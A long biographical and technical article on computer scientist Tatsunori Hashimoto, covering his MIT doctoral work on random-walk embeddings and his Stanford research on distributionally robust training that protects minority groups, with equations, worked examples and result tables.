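# Tatsunori Hashimoto: career and research, from a doctorate at MIT to a professorship at Stanford

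## What path led Hashimoto to a Stanford professorship, and what honours has he received?

Tatsunori Hashimoto is a computer scientist at Stanford University who uses statistics to study language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. He studies how these models fail and how to evaluate and train them. His profile for Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, says he approaches machine learning from the perspective of "robustness and worst-case performance". He studied at Harvard and received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2016. He then spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and worked at Microsoft before returning to Stanford as an assistant professor of computer science.

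By February 2026, the online computer science bibliography dblp listed 79 conference papers under *Tatsunori B. Hashimoto*, 75 of them from 2017 or later.

### Language models, loss and the trouble with averages

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A program that does this well can also write by picking a probable word, adding it to the text and predicting again. With further training, it can answer questions or follow instructions.

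The loss measures how wrong the model is on a given example. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.69. If it was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal settings, called parameters, to make the loss small.

A model cannot usually do equally well on everything, so its developers have to decide whose loss counts. The standard answer is to count every training example equally and take the mean. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out this procedure under its technical name, empirical risk minimization. For *n* training examples, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, it amounts to choosing

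$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss. In plain words, average-loss training selects the model with the lowest mean loss over the training data.

A model with a low average loss can still perform poorly on a minority group. Suppose that 90 of 100 training examples come from a majority group and 10 from a minority. One model has a loss of 0.1 on each majority example and 1.0 on each minority example, for a mean of 0.19. A second model has a loss of 0.2 on every example, for a mean of 0.20. Training to minimise average loss favours the first model, although its loss on the minority is five times as high as the second's. Collecting a thousand times more data in the same proportions would not change this. In *Distributional Robustness for Uniform Performance*, Hashimoto likewise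 writes that training on the average favours the majority "regardless of the quantity of data".

The effect is large in practice. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. After standard training, the model was right on 94.8% of new photographs overall. But when the researchers grouped the photographs by hair colour and gender, its accuracy on the group where it did worst, known as worst-group accuracy, was only 41.1%.

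### From Harvard to Microsoft

Hashimoto earned his undergraduate degree in statistics and mathematics at Harvard, where the statistician Edoardo Airoldi guided him, according to *Tatsu Hashimoto*, a page by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of his research. With Airoldi and Albert Shieh he wrote "Tree Preserving Embedding", which appeared in 2011 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. An embedding represents items, such as words, cells or the nodes of a network, as points in space, so that distance reflects similarity. Hashimoto later worked with all three kinds of item at MIT.

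The early part of the dblp entry almost certainly includes two papers by someone else with the same name. These papers, from 2005 and 2009, are on superconducting filters for mobile communications and weather radar. They appeared in a Japanese electronics journal, with co-authors who appear nowhere else in the entry, and neither is in the publication list on Hashimoto's Stanford University profile. Another 2009 paper, on an algorithm for drawing large networks, is probably his, because it lists his middle initial and its subject is close to his later work on graphs.

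None of these biographies gives the date of his Harvard degree. By 2012 he was publishing with the two MIT professors who supervised his doctorate, Tommi Jaakkola in machine learning and David Gifford in computational biology. He completed the doctorate in 2016 with a thesis, *Continuous representations and models from random walk diffusion limits*, on random walks and what they reveal about distance.

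In his curriculum vitae, John Duchi (2025) lists Hashimoto as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford from 2016 to 2019, whom he supervised jointly with Percy Liang. Duchi holds his post in statistics and electrical engineering and works on the mathematics of optimization; Liang is a computer scientist who works on language and machine learning. A shorter entry by Duchi, in *Students and Postdoctoral Researchers*, gives only the year 2019, evidently the year Hashimoto left the group. Schmidt Sciences says the postdoctoral work concerned the trade-off between a model's average and worst-case performance, which is the problem of the two groups above.

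He then went to Microsoft. The paper by Sagawa and colleagues, first posted in November 2019, gives him a Microsoft affiliation and e-mail address, while his three co-authors have Stanford addresses. His speaker page on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, lists him at Microsoft Semantic Machines. Microsoft describes Semantic Machines as a team that builds conversational assistants, with technology that lets Outlook Mobile users manage their calendars by talking to the program.

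The speaker page, however, makes the chronology less clear. It lists him as a Stanford professor with Semantic Machines as an "other" affiliation, and his talk is for a 2023 paper on adapting such assistants to users' data without exposing that data. Either he kept or renewed a connection with the team after he joined the faculty, or the page lists an old affiliation. Neither source gives his job title or his start and end dates with the team, but he was at Microsoft in late 2019, after the postdoc.

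### The Stanford appointment

The most likely year for his appointment at Stanford is 2020, though this is an inference. The Microsoft by-line of November 2019 sets the earliest plausible date. Stanford's School of Engineering, which includes the computer science department, later published two announcements of new faculty that omit him. The first lists eleven people who had arrived since 1 September 2019, and the second lists seven who had arrived since 2 September 2020. An arrival between the first announcement and the start of September 2020 would explain both omissions, but they could also be oversights, since neither list is described as complete.

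His own website also supports this, but only weakly. Its page on distributional robustness has the heading "Assistant Professor, Stanford" and describes the paper by Sagawa and colleagues as still to appear at a conference held in spring 2020. People update a website's heading more often than the text beneath it, so the heading may be newer. The first firmly dated statement of his title is in *Office Hours*, a May 2024 programme entry from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which introduced him as an assistant professor.

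Assistant professor is the most junior rank on the American tenure track, and Stanford appoints people to it for fixed terms. Sara Achour, who joined Hashimoto's department in 2020, was appointed for four years, according to a list of appointments from Stanford University (2020). If Hashimoto started in 2020 on similar terms, he would have come up for reappointment in 2024.

He was still an assistant professor of computer science on 18 November 2025, when he spoke at a public Stanford seminar on language models in Asia. His title appears in the seminar announcement, US-Asia Technology Management Center's *Recent Developments in AI and Large Language Models across Asia* (2025). This is the latest dated evidence of his rank, and he may have been promoted during 2026.

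### Three groups at Stanford

Hashimoto formally belongs to his department, but much of Stanford's research on language models happens in groups that span departments. Evidence of varying strength links him to three of these groups.

Hashimoto belongs to the Stanford NLP Group, which works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The group is part of the Stanford AI Lab and brings together faculty and students from computer science, linguistics, psychology and education. Christopher Manning started it in 2000, Dan Jurafsky joined in 2004 and Liang in 2012. In a history of its growth, the group lists Hashimoto as one of five further core faculty members in 2025, alongside Christopher Potts, Monica Lam, Diyi Yang and Yejin Choi. It had fewer than ten people in its earliest years and now has more than a hundred.

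The Stanford NLP Group has also drawn up an academic family tree of teachers and students that traces a line from the linguist Noam Chomsky through Joan Bresnan, Manning, Dan Klein and Liang to Hashimoto. The last link is based only on Hashimoto's postdoc, since his doctoral supervisors were at MIT and in different fields, and the group admits to "somewhat generously counting" it. Still, although Hashimoto had already published a paper on word embeddings at MIT, his first papers on programs that write sentences came from his years with Liang.

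The second group, the Stanford Machine Learning Group, works on statistical machine learning. It describes itself as a mix of people from AI, computer systems, theory and statistics, with topics ranging from the foundations of learning theory to large-scale algorithms for industry. One of those topics, reliable machine learning, is the closest fit for his work on worst-case performance. His biographies, including the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tatsunori B. Hashimoto*, list him in both this group and the NLP group.

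Liang directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), according to his Stanford University profile, and the NLP group lists the centre among its close associates. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on a broad range of data and then adapt to many uses; today's language models are the main example. Hashimoto is linked to the centre as a co-author of two papers with many contributors. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, is a survey with so many contributors that dblp shortens the list. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, has fifty authors and introduced HELM, a common set of tests for comparing models. These papers show that Hashimoto contributed to the centre's projects, but not that he holds a post there, and his biographies do not mention one.

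### Prizes, fellowships and grants

Several of Hashimoto's biographies credit him with "best paper awards at ICML and CHI", which slightly overstates the ICML award. In 2018 the conference gave its top award to two of more than 600 accepted papers. "Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization", which Hashimoto wrote as first author with Megha Srivastava, Hongseok Namkoong and Liang, was one of three runners-up, according to a news report from the time, Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018). The paper is about protecting minority groups that the developer cannot identify. Being one of five papers chosen from more than 600 is a considerable distinction, but the biographies should describe it as a runner-up award.

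The award from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, is harder to match to a paper. The dblp entry lists only two CHI papers, so the prize presumably belongs to one of them. Both came from a collaboration with Mitchell Gordon and Michael Bernstein on what a model should do when the people who label its training data disagree. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* appeared in 2021. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer specify whose judgments a classifier should follow. *Jury Learning* is the more likely winner, but its page on the site of Stanford's human-computer interaction group lists no prize, and the biographies give neither a title nor a year.

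"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models", which offers a way to detect whether a model has seen a test's questions during training, seems to have received an honourable mention among the outstanding papers at ICLR in 2024. Hashimoto's biographies, including the one for that conference, do not list the honour, and dblp does not record prizes, so it needs confirmation from ICLR.

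He is also a Kavli fellow and has won a Sony research award. He had received both honours by May 2024, since ICLR's programme entry mentions them, but the entry does not give the years. The Kavli title normally goes to young scientists whom the US National Academy of Sciences invites to its Kavli Frontiers of Science symposia, though his biographies do not specify that programme.

The funders of Hashimoto's two grants have published what the grants are for. Amazon Science's *Tatsunori Hashimoto* lists a 2023 Amazon Research Award in generative AI for the project "Alpaca farm: an open framework for language model safety research & development". AlpacaFarm is a simulator for methods that train language models on human feedback.

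Schmidt Sciences funds Hashimoto through its programme on the Science of Trustworthy AI. The stated aim is to develop safety metrics that can identify "emergent, unsafe AI capabilities proactively", meaning before they cause harm. The funder does not give the year or amount of the grant. Another version of its page lists the grant under the programme name "AI Safety Science".

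## What did he show in his doctorate at MIT?

Hashimoto's doctoral work was about embeddings, which represent items as points in space. By the mid-2010s, programs could use a large body of text to assign words positions that were good enough to solve analogies, but researchers had a poor understanding of why this worked. In *Continuous representations and models from random walk diffusion limits*, Hashimoto (2016) asked whether a general theory could explain it. His theory assumes that items already have positions in a hidden space, and that people observe only traces of those positions, such as which products customers buy together or which words appear near each other. A good embedding method uses these traces to recover the distances between items in the hidden space.

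In *Representations from Random Walk Diffusions*, a short overview on his website, Hashimoto groups the papers into three problems: networks, words and measurements of single cells. Jaakkola, one of his two advisers, co-authored the work on all three, and Gifford, the other, co-authored the work on cells.

### Random walks and diffusion limits

In a random walk on a network, a walker at a node picks one of the links leading out of it at random, follows it to the next node and repeats. If four nodes are linked in a row, A–B–C–D, a walker at A can only go to B, while a walker at B goes to A or C with probability one half each.

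In the long run, this walker spends a sixth of the time at A, a third at B, a third at C and a sixth at D. These shares are the walk's stationary distribution. The expected hitting time is the average number of steps the walker needs to reach a given node for the first time. For D, it is 5 steps from C, 8 from B and 9 from A. It takes 5 steps from C, even though C is next to D, because half the time the walker leaves C away from D and has to come back.

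Large networks have too many paths for this kind of calculation to reveal much. But if the nodes are closer together and the walker takes shorter, more frequent steps, its path approaches a continuous random motion called a diffusion, like that of a pollen grain in water. This diffusion is the walk's diffusion limit. Mathematicians have exact formulas for many properties of diffusions, and Hashimoto used them to approximate the same properties of walks on large networks.

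### Hidden distances in networks

Hashimoto, Sun and Jaakkola (2014), in *Metric recovery from directed unweighted graphs*, studied networks whose links have a direction but no length. In their model, each node has a hidden position *x* and links to every node within a radius ε(*x*), which varies from place to place. The density *p*(*x*) describes how crowded the nodes are around *x*. The diffusion limit of a walk on this network is

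$$dY = \frac{\varepsilon(Y)^2}{3}\,\nabla \log p(Y)\,dt + \frac{\varepsilon(Y)}{\sqrt{3}}\,dW$$

The first term is a steady drift towards more crowded regions. The second is random jitter, which is larger where links reach further. From this equation the three authors worked out the stationary distribution π. For a network of *n* nodes, with *c* a constant,

$$n\,\pi(x) \to c\,\frac{p(x)}{\varepsilon(x)^2}$$

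The walker therefore spends the most time where nodes are crowded and links are short. The number of links leaving a node is proportional to *p*(*x*)ε(*x*)^*d* in *d* dimensions, which gives a second equation. Together the two equations determine the density and the radius. To estimate the distance between two nodes that are far apart, one gives each link a length equal to the radius at its starting node and finds the shortest route.

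This is surprising for networks in which every node links to its *k* nearest neighbours. Every node has the same number of outgoing links, so counting them can't measure crowding, but the walk still can. On these networks, the density estimate ranks nodes in the same order as a basic version of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages.

Hashimoto and his coauthors tried the method on a network of Amazon products, in which each product links to others that its buyers also bought. Products in regions of high estimated density tended to sell better. Two standard measures of a node's importance, betweenness and closeness, were not related to sales. Sales are only an indirect check, because the products' true positions are unknown. In simulations with known positions, however, the estimates were close to the true values.

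The expected hitting time itself would be a simpler distance, but it fails on large networks, though it at least gets the order right in the row of four nodes. Ulrike von Luxburg, Agnes Radl and Matthias Hein had already shown this failure for networks with two-way links. *From random walks to distances on unweighted graphs* (Hashimoto, Sun and Jaakkola, 2015) explained it and extended the result to one-way links. In two or more dimensions, a walker rarely finds a single target node quickly. By the time it arrives, it has wandered so long that its starting point no longer matters, and for large *n* the expected hitting time is roughly 1/π(target). The effect was already visible with 3,000 nodes.

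Their remedy is to give long walks less weight. If *T* is the number of steps to the target, the new measure is

$$-\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta T}\right]$$

up to a scaling factor, where 𝔼 denotes an average over walks and β sets how heavily to discount each step. In the row of four nodes, halving the weight at each step (β ≈ 0.69) puts D at 1.31 from C, 2.56 from B and 3.26 from A. These values are much closer to the true proportions of 1, 2 and 3 than the hitting times of 5, 8 and 9. A very small β brings back the problem with hitting times. A very large β gives the shortest path, which a single false link can ruin. The authors proved that a suitable β in between recovers the hidden distances, once one adjusts the walk to cancel its drift towards crowded regions.

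They then tested the measure on 11,042 papers joined by citations, deleting one citation at a time and checking whether each method ranked the missing pair above pairs with no link. The new measure did best, ahead of shortest paths, hitting times and two methods based on shared neighbours. It also did best at separating strong from weak word associations, but only in a version that ignores one-step jumps.

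The theory assumes that the network comes from points in a space. The 2014 method also needs the number of dimensions as an input, and its proof requires many links per node. In two dimensions, the number of links per node must grow faster than the square root of *n* log *n*, though the simulations worked with far fewer. More seriously, the proofs for one-way links assume a smoothness condition, roughly that nodes close together have similar chances of being visited. Mathematicians had proved this condition for two-way links, but it was a conjecture for one-way links, the case Hashimoto set out to solve.

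### Distances between words

The work on words treats text as a random walk through a space of meanings. Psychologists had proposed such spaces decades earlier. In 1973 David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson used people's judgments of similarity to place words in a space, and could predict how people would answer analogy questions. In *Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes*, Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2015) begin with a simple model in which the probability that word *j* follows word *i* is proportional to exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖²/σ²), where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the words' positions and σ sets the typical length of a step. Nearby words follow each other often, and taking the logarithm of the probability gives a squared distance.

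The published version, Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2016), in *Word Embeddings as Metric Recovery in Semantic Spaces*, makes the result more general. The chance of moving from one word to the next can depend on distance in some unknown way, as long as very long jumps are rare enough. Over many steps the details average out, much as sums of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve. Let *C*ᵢⱼ be the number of times word *j* appears a set number of steps after word *i*. With enough text, a large enough vocabulary and suitable units of distance,

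$$-\log C_{ij} - a_i - b_j \to \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ correct for how common each word is. For equally common words, adding 1 to the squared distance cuts the number of co-occurrences by a factor of about 2.7.

This formula links two popular embedding programs of the time, GloVe and word2vec. GloVe chooses a vector *x*ᵢ for each word and a second vector *c*ⱼ for each word as context, so that 2⟨*x*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ⟩ plus two correction terms is close to log *C*ᵢⱼ. The brackets denote the inner product, which satisfies

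$$2\langle x_i, c_j\rangle = \lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \lVert c_j\rVert^2 - \lVert x_i - c_j\rVert^2$$

The correction terms can absorb the two squared lengths, so GloVe in effect fits squared distances to log counts. Similar algebra turns word2vec into a weighted form of stochastic neighbour embedding, an existing method for drawing maps of data. If text followed the random-walk model, the true word positions would be an optimal solution for both programs. The faster version of word2vec that people use in practice needs a further assumption linking the length of a word's vector to its frequency.

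Hashimoto and colleagues also wrote a program, metric regression, that fits the formula directly. If distance is what matters, metric regression should do about as well as the established programs. They trained all the programs on 5.8 billion words from Wikipedia and news articles and gave them reasoning questions. To answer "king is to man as queen is to what?", a program computes the position *man* − *king* + *queen* and picks the nearest word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with straight-line distance and then with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of vectors.

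| Test | Metric regression | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google analogies, meaning | 75.5 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 76.4 | 71.4 / 73.4 |
| Google analogies, grammar | 70.9 / 70.8 | 68.6 / 71.9 | 70.9 / 73.3 |
| SAT analogies | 39.2 / 37.8 | 36.9 / 35.5 | 42.0 / 42.0 |
| Choosing a word of the same class | 87.6 / 84.6 | 74.6 / 80.1 | 76.4 / 84.6 |
| Completing a sequence | 58.3 / 59.0 | 53.0 / 58.9 | 54.4 / 56.2 |

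The Google set has 19,544 questions. The SAT set has 374 multiple-choice questions from American college admission tests and guidebooks, and guessing would get 20% of them right. Hashimoto and his co-authors built the last two tests, with 215 and 220 questions, before training any embeddings. Overall, metric regression did about as well as its rivals. With cosine similarity, it and GloVe both got 73.7% of the Google questions right, and word2vec got 73.3%. These scores are consistent with the theory, but they do not show that the older programs work because they recover distances.

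An experiment that used no running text supports the idea of a space of meanings more directly. Hashimoto and his coauthors placed 4,845 words in a space using a survey in which people named the word they associated with a prompt. These positions gave correct answers to 83.3% of the Google questions about meaning that the vocabulary covered, compared with 70.7% for metric regression trained on text. On grammar questions, the survey positions scored only 8.2%, compared with 76.9% for metric regression, probably because people's associations reflect meaning rather than word endings.

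The method also works on objects other than words. Hashimoto and his co-authors linked 4,000 images of handwritten digits to their nearest neighbours, recorded random walks through the images as "sentences" and ran word-embedding programs on them. In the resulting two-dimensional maps, even the weakest of these programs put images of the same digit together 68% of the time. Two standard mapping methods, PCA and Isomap, did so 48% and 49% of the time, though t-SNE, which is designed to separate clusters, reached 91%.

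Hashimoto and his co-authors call the random walk a toy model, and ordinary English does not fit it in at least two ways. A walker that steps onto "the" loses the topic of the sentence, because almost any word can follow. A very common word also has to sit close to every other word, which is hard to arrange in space. The 2015 version deals with both problems by adding a hidden topic that moves through the space while the words change. The second problem also showed up in the data when they counted how often the same word was the nearest neighbour of other words. This statistic should stay between about 1 and 3 for points in ordinary space, and it was 2.21 for Wikipedia without "the" and 3.46 with it.

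Researchers were still arguing about word analogies in 2021. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) disputed a different explanation, proposed in 2019, and described embeddings as only "(weakly)" encoding these regularities as directions.

### Cells that can be measured only once

Gifford's field was genomics, and Hashimoto also wrote several papers with him outside the three problems of the thesis. "Universal Count Correction for High-Throughput Sequencing" (2014), also written with Matthew Edwards, presents a method called FIXSEQ. Biologists count how many fragments of DNA or RNA match each position in the genome, but these counts vary more than standard software assumes, so a chance pile-up can look like a real signal. FIXSEQ corrects the counts before analysis. Metric regression allows for the same kind of excess variation in word counts. Another paper,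 with Haoyang Zeng as first author, describes GERV (2016), a program that predicts which small differences in DNA change how strongly transcription factors bind to it. Transcription factors are proteins that help switch genes on and off.

The two advisers' fields came together in Hashimoto, Gifford and Jaakkola (2016), in *Learning Population-Level Diffusions with Generative RNNs*. Biologists want to know how stem cells turn into mature cells, but measuring the activity of a cell's genes usually destroys the cell. They can therefore sample different cells on different days but cannot follow any one of them. The paper models each cell as a ball rolling down a bumpy landscape:

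$$dX = -\nabla\Psi(X)\,dt + \sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,dW$$

Here *X* is the activity of the cell's genes, Ψ is the height of the landscape and σ sets the amount of random jitter. The task is to find Ψ from the samples.

Snapshots of a population cannot reveal how it moves unless the motion is restricted. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a population spread evenly over a disc. If the disc rotates, every snapshot looks the same as if nothing had moved. A landscape rules out such rotation, because a ball cannot roll downhill in a circle. They proved that snapshots throughout the process determine the landscape wherever there are cells. With only a few snapshots and more than one gene, exact recovery remained a conjecture, but they proved that approximate recovery is possible if the population has nearly settled by the last snapshot.

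To fit the landscape, their program simulates cells rolling down it in small steps. The simulation is a recurrent neural network, which feeds each output back in as its next input. The program then compares the simulated and real populations by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. This choice follows from a 1998 theorem by Richard Jordan, David Kinderlehrer and Felix Otto. They proved that, at each moment, a population governed by such a landscape moves closer to its settled state while staying near its current one in Wasserstein distance. *Learning of Population Dynamics* (2025) applies this theorem to the same kind of problem.

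The test used embryonic stem cells that began to mature after biologists removed a substance that keeps them in their original state. The data covered 933 cells from the day of removal, 303 from day two, 683 from day four and 798 from day seven. Hashimoto and his coauthors trained the model on only the first and last days, using the five or ten genes that changed most between them, and predicted gene activity on day four. Of the models tested, only theirs was more accurate than simply assuming that day four looked like day seven. It also correctly predicted that cells on day four would split into two groups by their activity of one gene, Krt8, although neither training day showed such a split.

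This is a modest success on one day of one experiment. With a few hundred cells per day, the model could accurately predict at most about ten of the 24,175 genes in the data. The landscape also leaves out processes that matter in living tissue. Genes whose activity rises and falls in a repeating cycle, as some do when cells divide, produce circular motion, which the model excludes. If one type of cell multiplies faster than another, the population changes even when no individual cell does, and the model would wrongly count that change as movement.

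## What did he work on as a postdoc with Percy Liang and John Duchi?

At Stanford, Hashimoto studied models that do well on average but badly for some of their users. He and his co-authors looked for training methods that protect a minority, even when the developer does not know who belongs to it. He also worked with Liang on programs that write sentences and on ways to judge their output.

### How a minority disappears from the data

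Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, the ICML runner-up, showed that poor service to a minority can get worse over time. Developers often retrain a model on data from its current users. People whom the model serves badly tend to leave, so they provide no data for the next version. The paper describes the number of users in group *k* from one round to the next as

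$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\mathcal{R}_k) + b_k$$

where λ is the expected number of users, 𝓡 the group's average loss, ν the fraction of users who stay at that loss and *b* the number of newcomers.

Suppose a service has 900 majority users and 100 minority users. Its model errs on 10% of majority requests and 50% of minority requests, and the same percentage of each group leaves each month. Each month 90 new majority users and 10 new minority users join. The majority stays at 900, while the minority falls to 60 after one month, 40 after two and 30 after three, and settles at 20. The minority's share of all users drops from 10% to about 2%, even if the model never changes. Retraining to minimize average loss would then give the minority even less weight, and its error rate would probably rise.

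Starting with equal groups does not prevent this. In one of the paper's examples, the right prediction is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the squared distance from the right prediction. With 500 users in each group, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 0, which is fair to both. But if chance makes the groups 510 and 490, the best prediction moves slightly towards the larger group's value. Under the paper's retention rule, a fraction e^(−loss) of each group's users stays, so the gap of 20 users grows to 22 in the next round. The gap keeps growing, and the prediction drifts further towards the larger group's value.

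### Protecting groups that nobody has identified

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for the worst case over a set of possible data distributions instead of for the average. Hashimoto and his co-authors used the set of all distributions *Q* that result from reweighting the data distribution *P* by a limited amount:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r) = \sup_{Q:\; D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\,\le\, r} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta; Z)\right]$$

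Here *Z* is an example and sup means the highest value over the set. The chi-squared divergence *D* measures the amount of reweighting, and the radius *r* limits it. If *Q* multiplies an example's weight by *w*, the divergence is the average of (*w* − 1)² over *P*.

This protects unknown groups because every group is a reweighting of the whole population. For a group that makes up 10% of users, the reweighting multiplies its members' weight by ten and everyone else's by zero. The paper proves that a minority with share α always lies within a radius of (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for a 10% group. A developer therefore only needs to decide how small a group to protect. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the loss of any group of that size or larger, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on all of their losses.

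In the earlier example of two models, average-loss training narrowly favored the one that failed the 10% minority. With a radius of 81, DRO gives that model a loss of 1.0 and the even-handed one a loss of 0.2, so it selects the even-handed model. It does this without labels showing which examples belong to the minority.

Searching over all reweightings directly would be awkward, but the worst case equals a simpler expression, its dual form:

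$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{ C\left(\mathbb{E}_P\left[\,[\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta]_+^2\,\right]\right)^{1/2} + \eta \right\}$$

The symbol inf means the lowest value over all thresholds η, and the plus sign turns negative numbers into zero. The constant *C* grows as the smallest protected group shrinks. Examples with a loss below the threshold contribute nothing, and each of the others contributes the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold. Because this is an average over the data, developers can use it with ordinary training methods.

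If the worst-case loss stays low enough, the minority's share also stays above a chosen floor in later rounds, though the authors admit this condition is hard to verify in practice. In a simulation with two groups that started out equal, average-loss training usually performed poorly on one of them after about 300 rounds, while DRO kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

They also tested the method on people, using an autocomplete program for tweets. The training data were 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. The researchers trained simple language models on five mixtures, with 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets in African-American English. For each mixture, they trained one model to minimize average loss and another with DRO. A total of 1,000 crowdworkers tested the ten models. For each model, 50 workers retyped ten tweets in one dialect and another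 50 did so in the other. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the program.

The researchers put these answers into the user model above to simulate what would happen over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight decrease for the majority. This is evidence that the training method matters to users, but only indirect evidence about the feedback loop, because no one left a service and the researchers assigned the dialects to workers regardless of how they spoke.

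The goal of helping the worst-off group follows the philosopher John Rawls, and the authors acknowledge that it is open to the same objections as his theory, such as extreme aversion to risk. They also advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The examples DRO emphasises may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Outliers and noisy labels

A high loss can mean the model serves someone badly, but it can also mean the example is wrong or meaningless. Traditional robust statistics discards such outliers, whereas DRO gives them more weight. Hashimoto and his co-authors raised this problem and left open whether one method could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

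In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa, Hashimoto and Liang trained language models on a mixture of 10% Yelp reviews and 90% news, then tested them on reviews. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 32 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. Adding the news raised perplexity on reviews from 32 to 43. Applying DRO to arbitrary sets of sentences raised it further, to more than 80, because the worst-case set could consist entirely of garbled sentences.

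To solve this, they sorted sentences into topics and took the worst case over mixtures of topics. They also subtracted an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty, so that training would not concentrate on news just because news is harder to predict. This version lowered perplexity by 5.5 points compared with standard training.

In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong gave a different answer, which was to take the worst case over groups of inputs and use the expected loss for each input instead of the observed loss. Suppose half of the people with identical records reoffend. Any prediction will be wrong for some of them by chance, and ordinary DRO can treat just those people as a badly served "group". Averaging over people with the same record prevents this.

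Real data rarely include many identical records, so the method assumes that expected loss changes smoothly between similar records and uses information from them. This should reduce the effect of random label errors, but it would not help if the labels were consistently wrong for a group of similar records.

### Group DRO and the need for regularization

If the developer knows which group each training example belongs to, the worst case is much easier to define. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to minimise the highest average loss of any group:

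$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,\in\,g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

where *n* with subscript *g* is the number of training examples in group *g*, and ℓ with subscript *i* is the loss on example *i*. Their algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss and adjusts the model accordingly. It takes less than 5% longer than standard training. The model does not need to know the group when it makes predictions.

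They tested group DRO on three tasks, each with a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, the model must tell water birds from land birds, but most water birds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show water birds on land. The CelebA task is the hair-colour test in which blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

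At first, group DRO barely improved worst-group accuracy on two of the tasks. Accuracy stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. Large neural networks can memorise nearly all their training examples, including those from small groups. The training loss is then close to zero for every group, so the average and worst-case losses are both already near their minimum, and the failures appear only on new examples.

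The researchers fixed this with regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. They either stopped training early or penalized large parameter values, up to 10,000 times more strongly than usual. Lowering one group's loss then meant raising another's, so the choice of objective mattered. With a strong penalty, average-loss training reached 37.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, while group DRO reached 86.7%.

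A further adjustment added *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples, because small groups are easier to memorise. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. After a search over training settings, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Sampling all groups equally | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
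| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO reduced average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points compared with average-loss training.

### Does simple balancing work as well?

The middle column of the table suggests that much of the gain comes from balancing the groups. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) balanced the groups by discarding data until every group was as small as the smallest. Average worst-group accuracy on these three datasets and a fourth, made up of online comments, was 78.8%, against 80.5% for group DRO, and training was about seven times faster. With a wider search over settings, even average-loss training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in the table.

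The exception was MultiNLI, where group DRO scored 78.0% and discarding data scored 68.9%. So group DRO still does better on some tasks, but its large gains over average-loss training on the image tasks were partly due to a weak baseline.

Hashimoto later helped explain why discarding data works so well. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, studied excess risk, which is how much more often a classifier errs than the best possible one. They tested on equal numbers from both groups and asked how well the best algorithm could do on the hardest problem in a broad class. When the two groups are the two classes to tell apart, the excess risk is at least

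$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

where *n* with subscript min is the number of minority examples. Having more majority examples does not lower this limit. Even someone who knew everything about cats could not reliably tell cats from dogs after seeing only a few dogs. A simple method that discards the excess majority data achieves the same rate, up to a constant factor, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better on the hardest problems.

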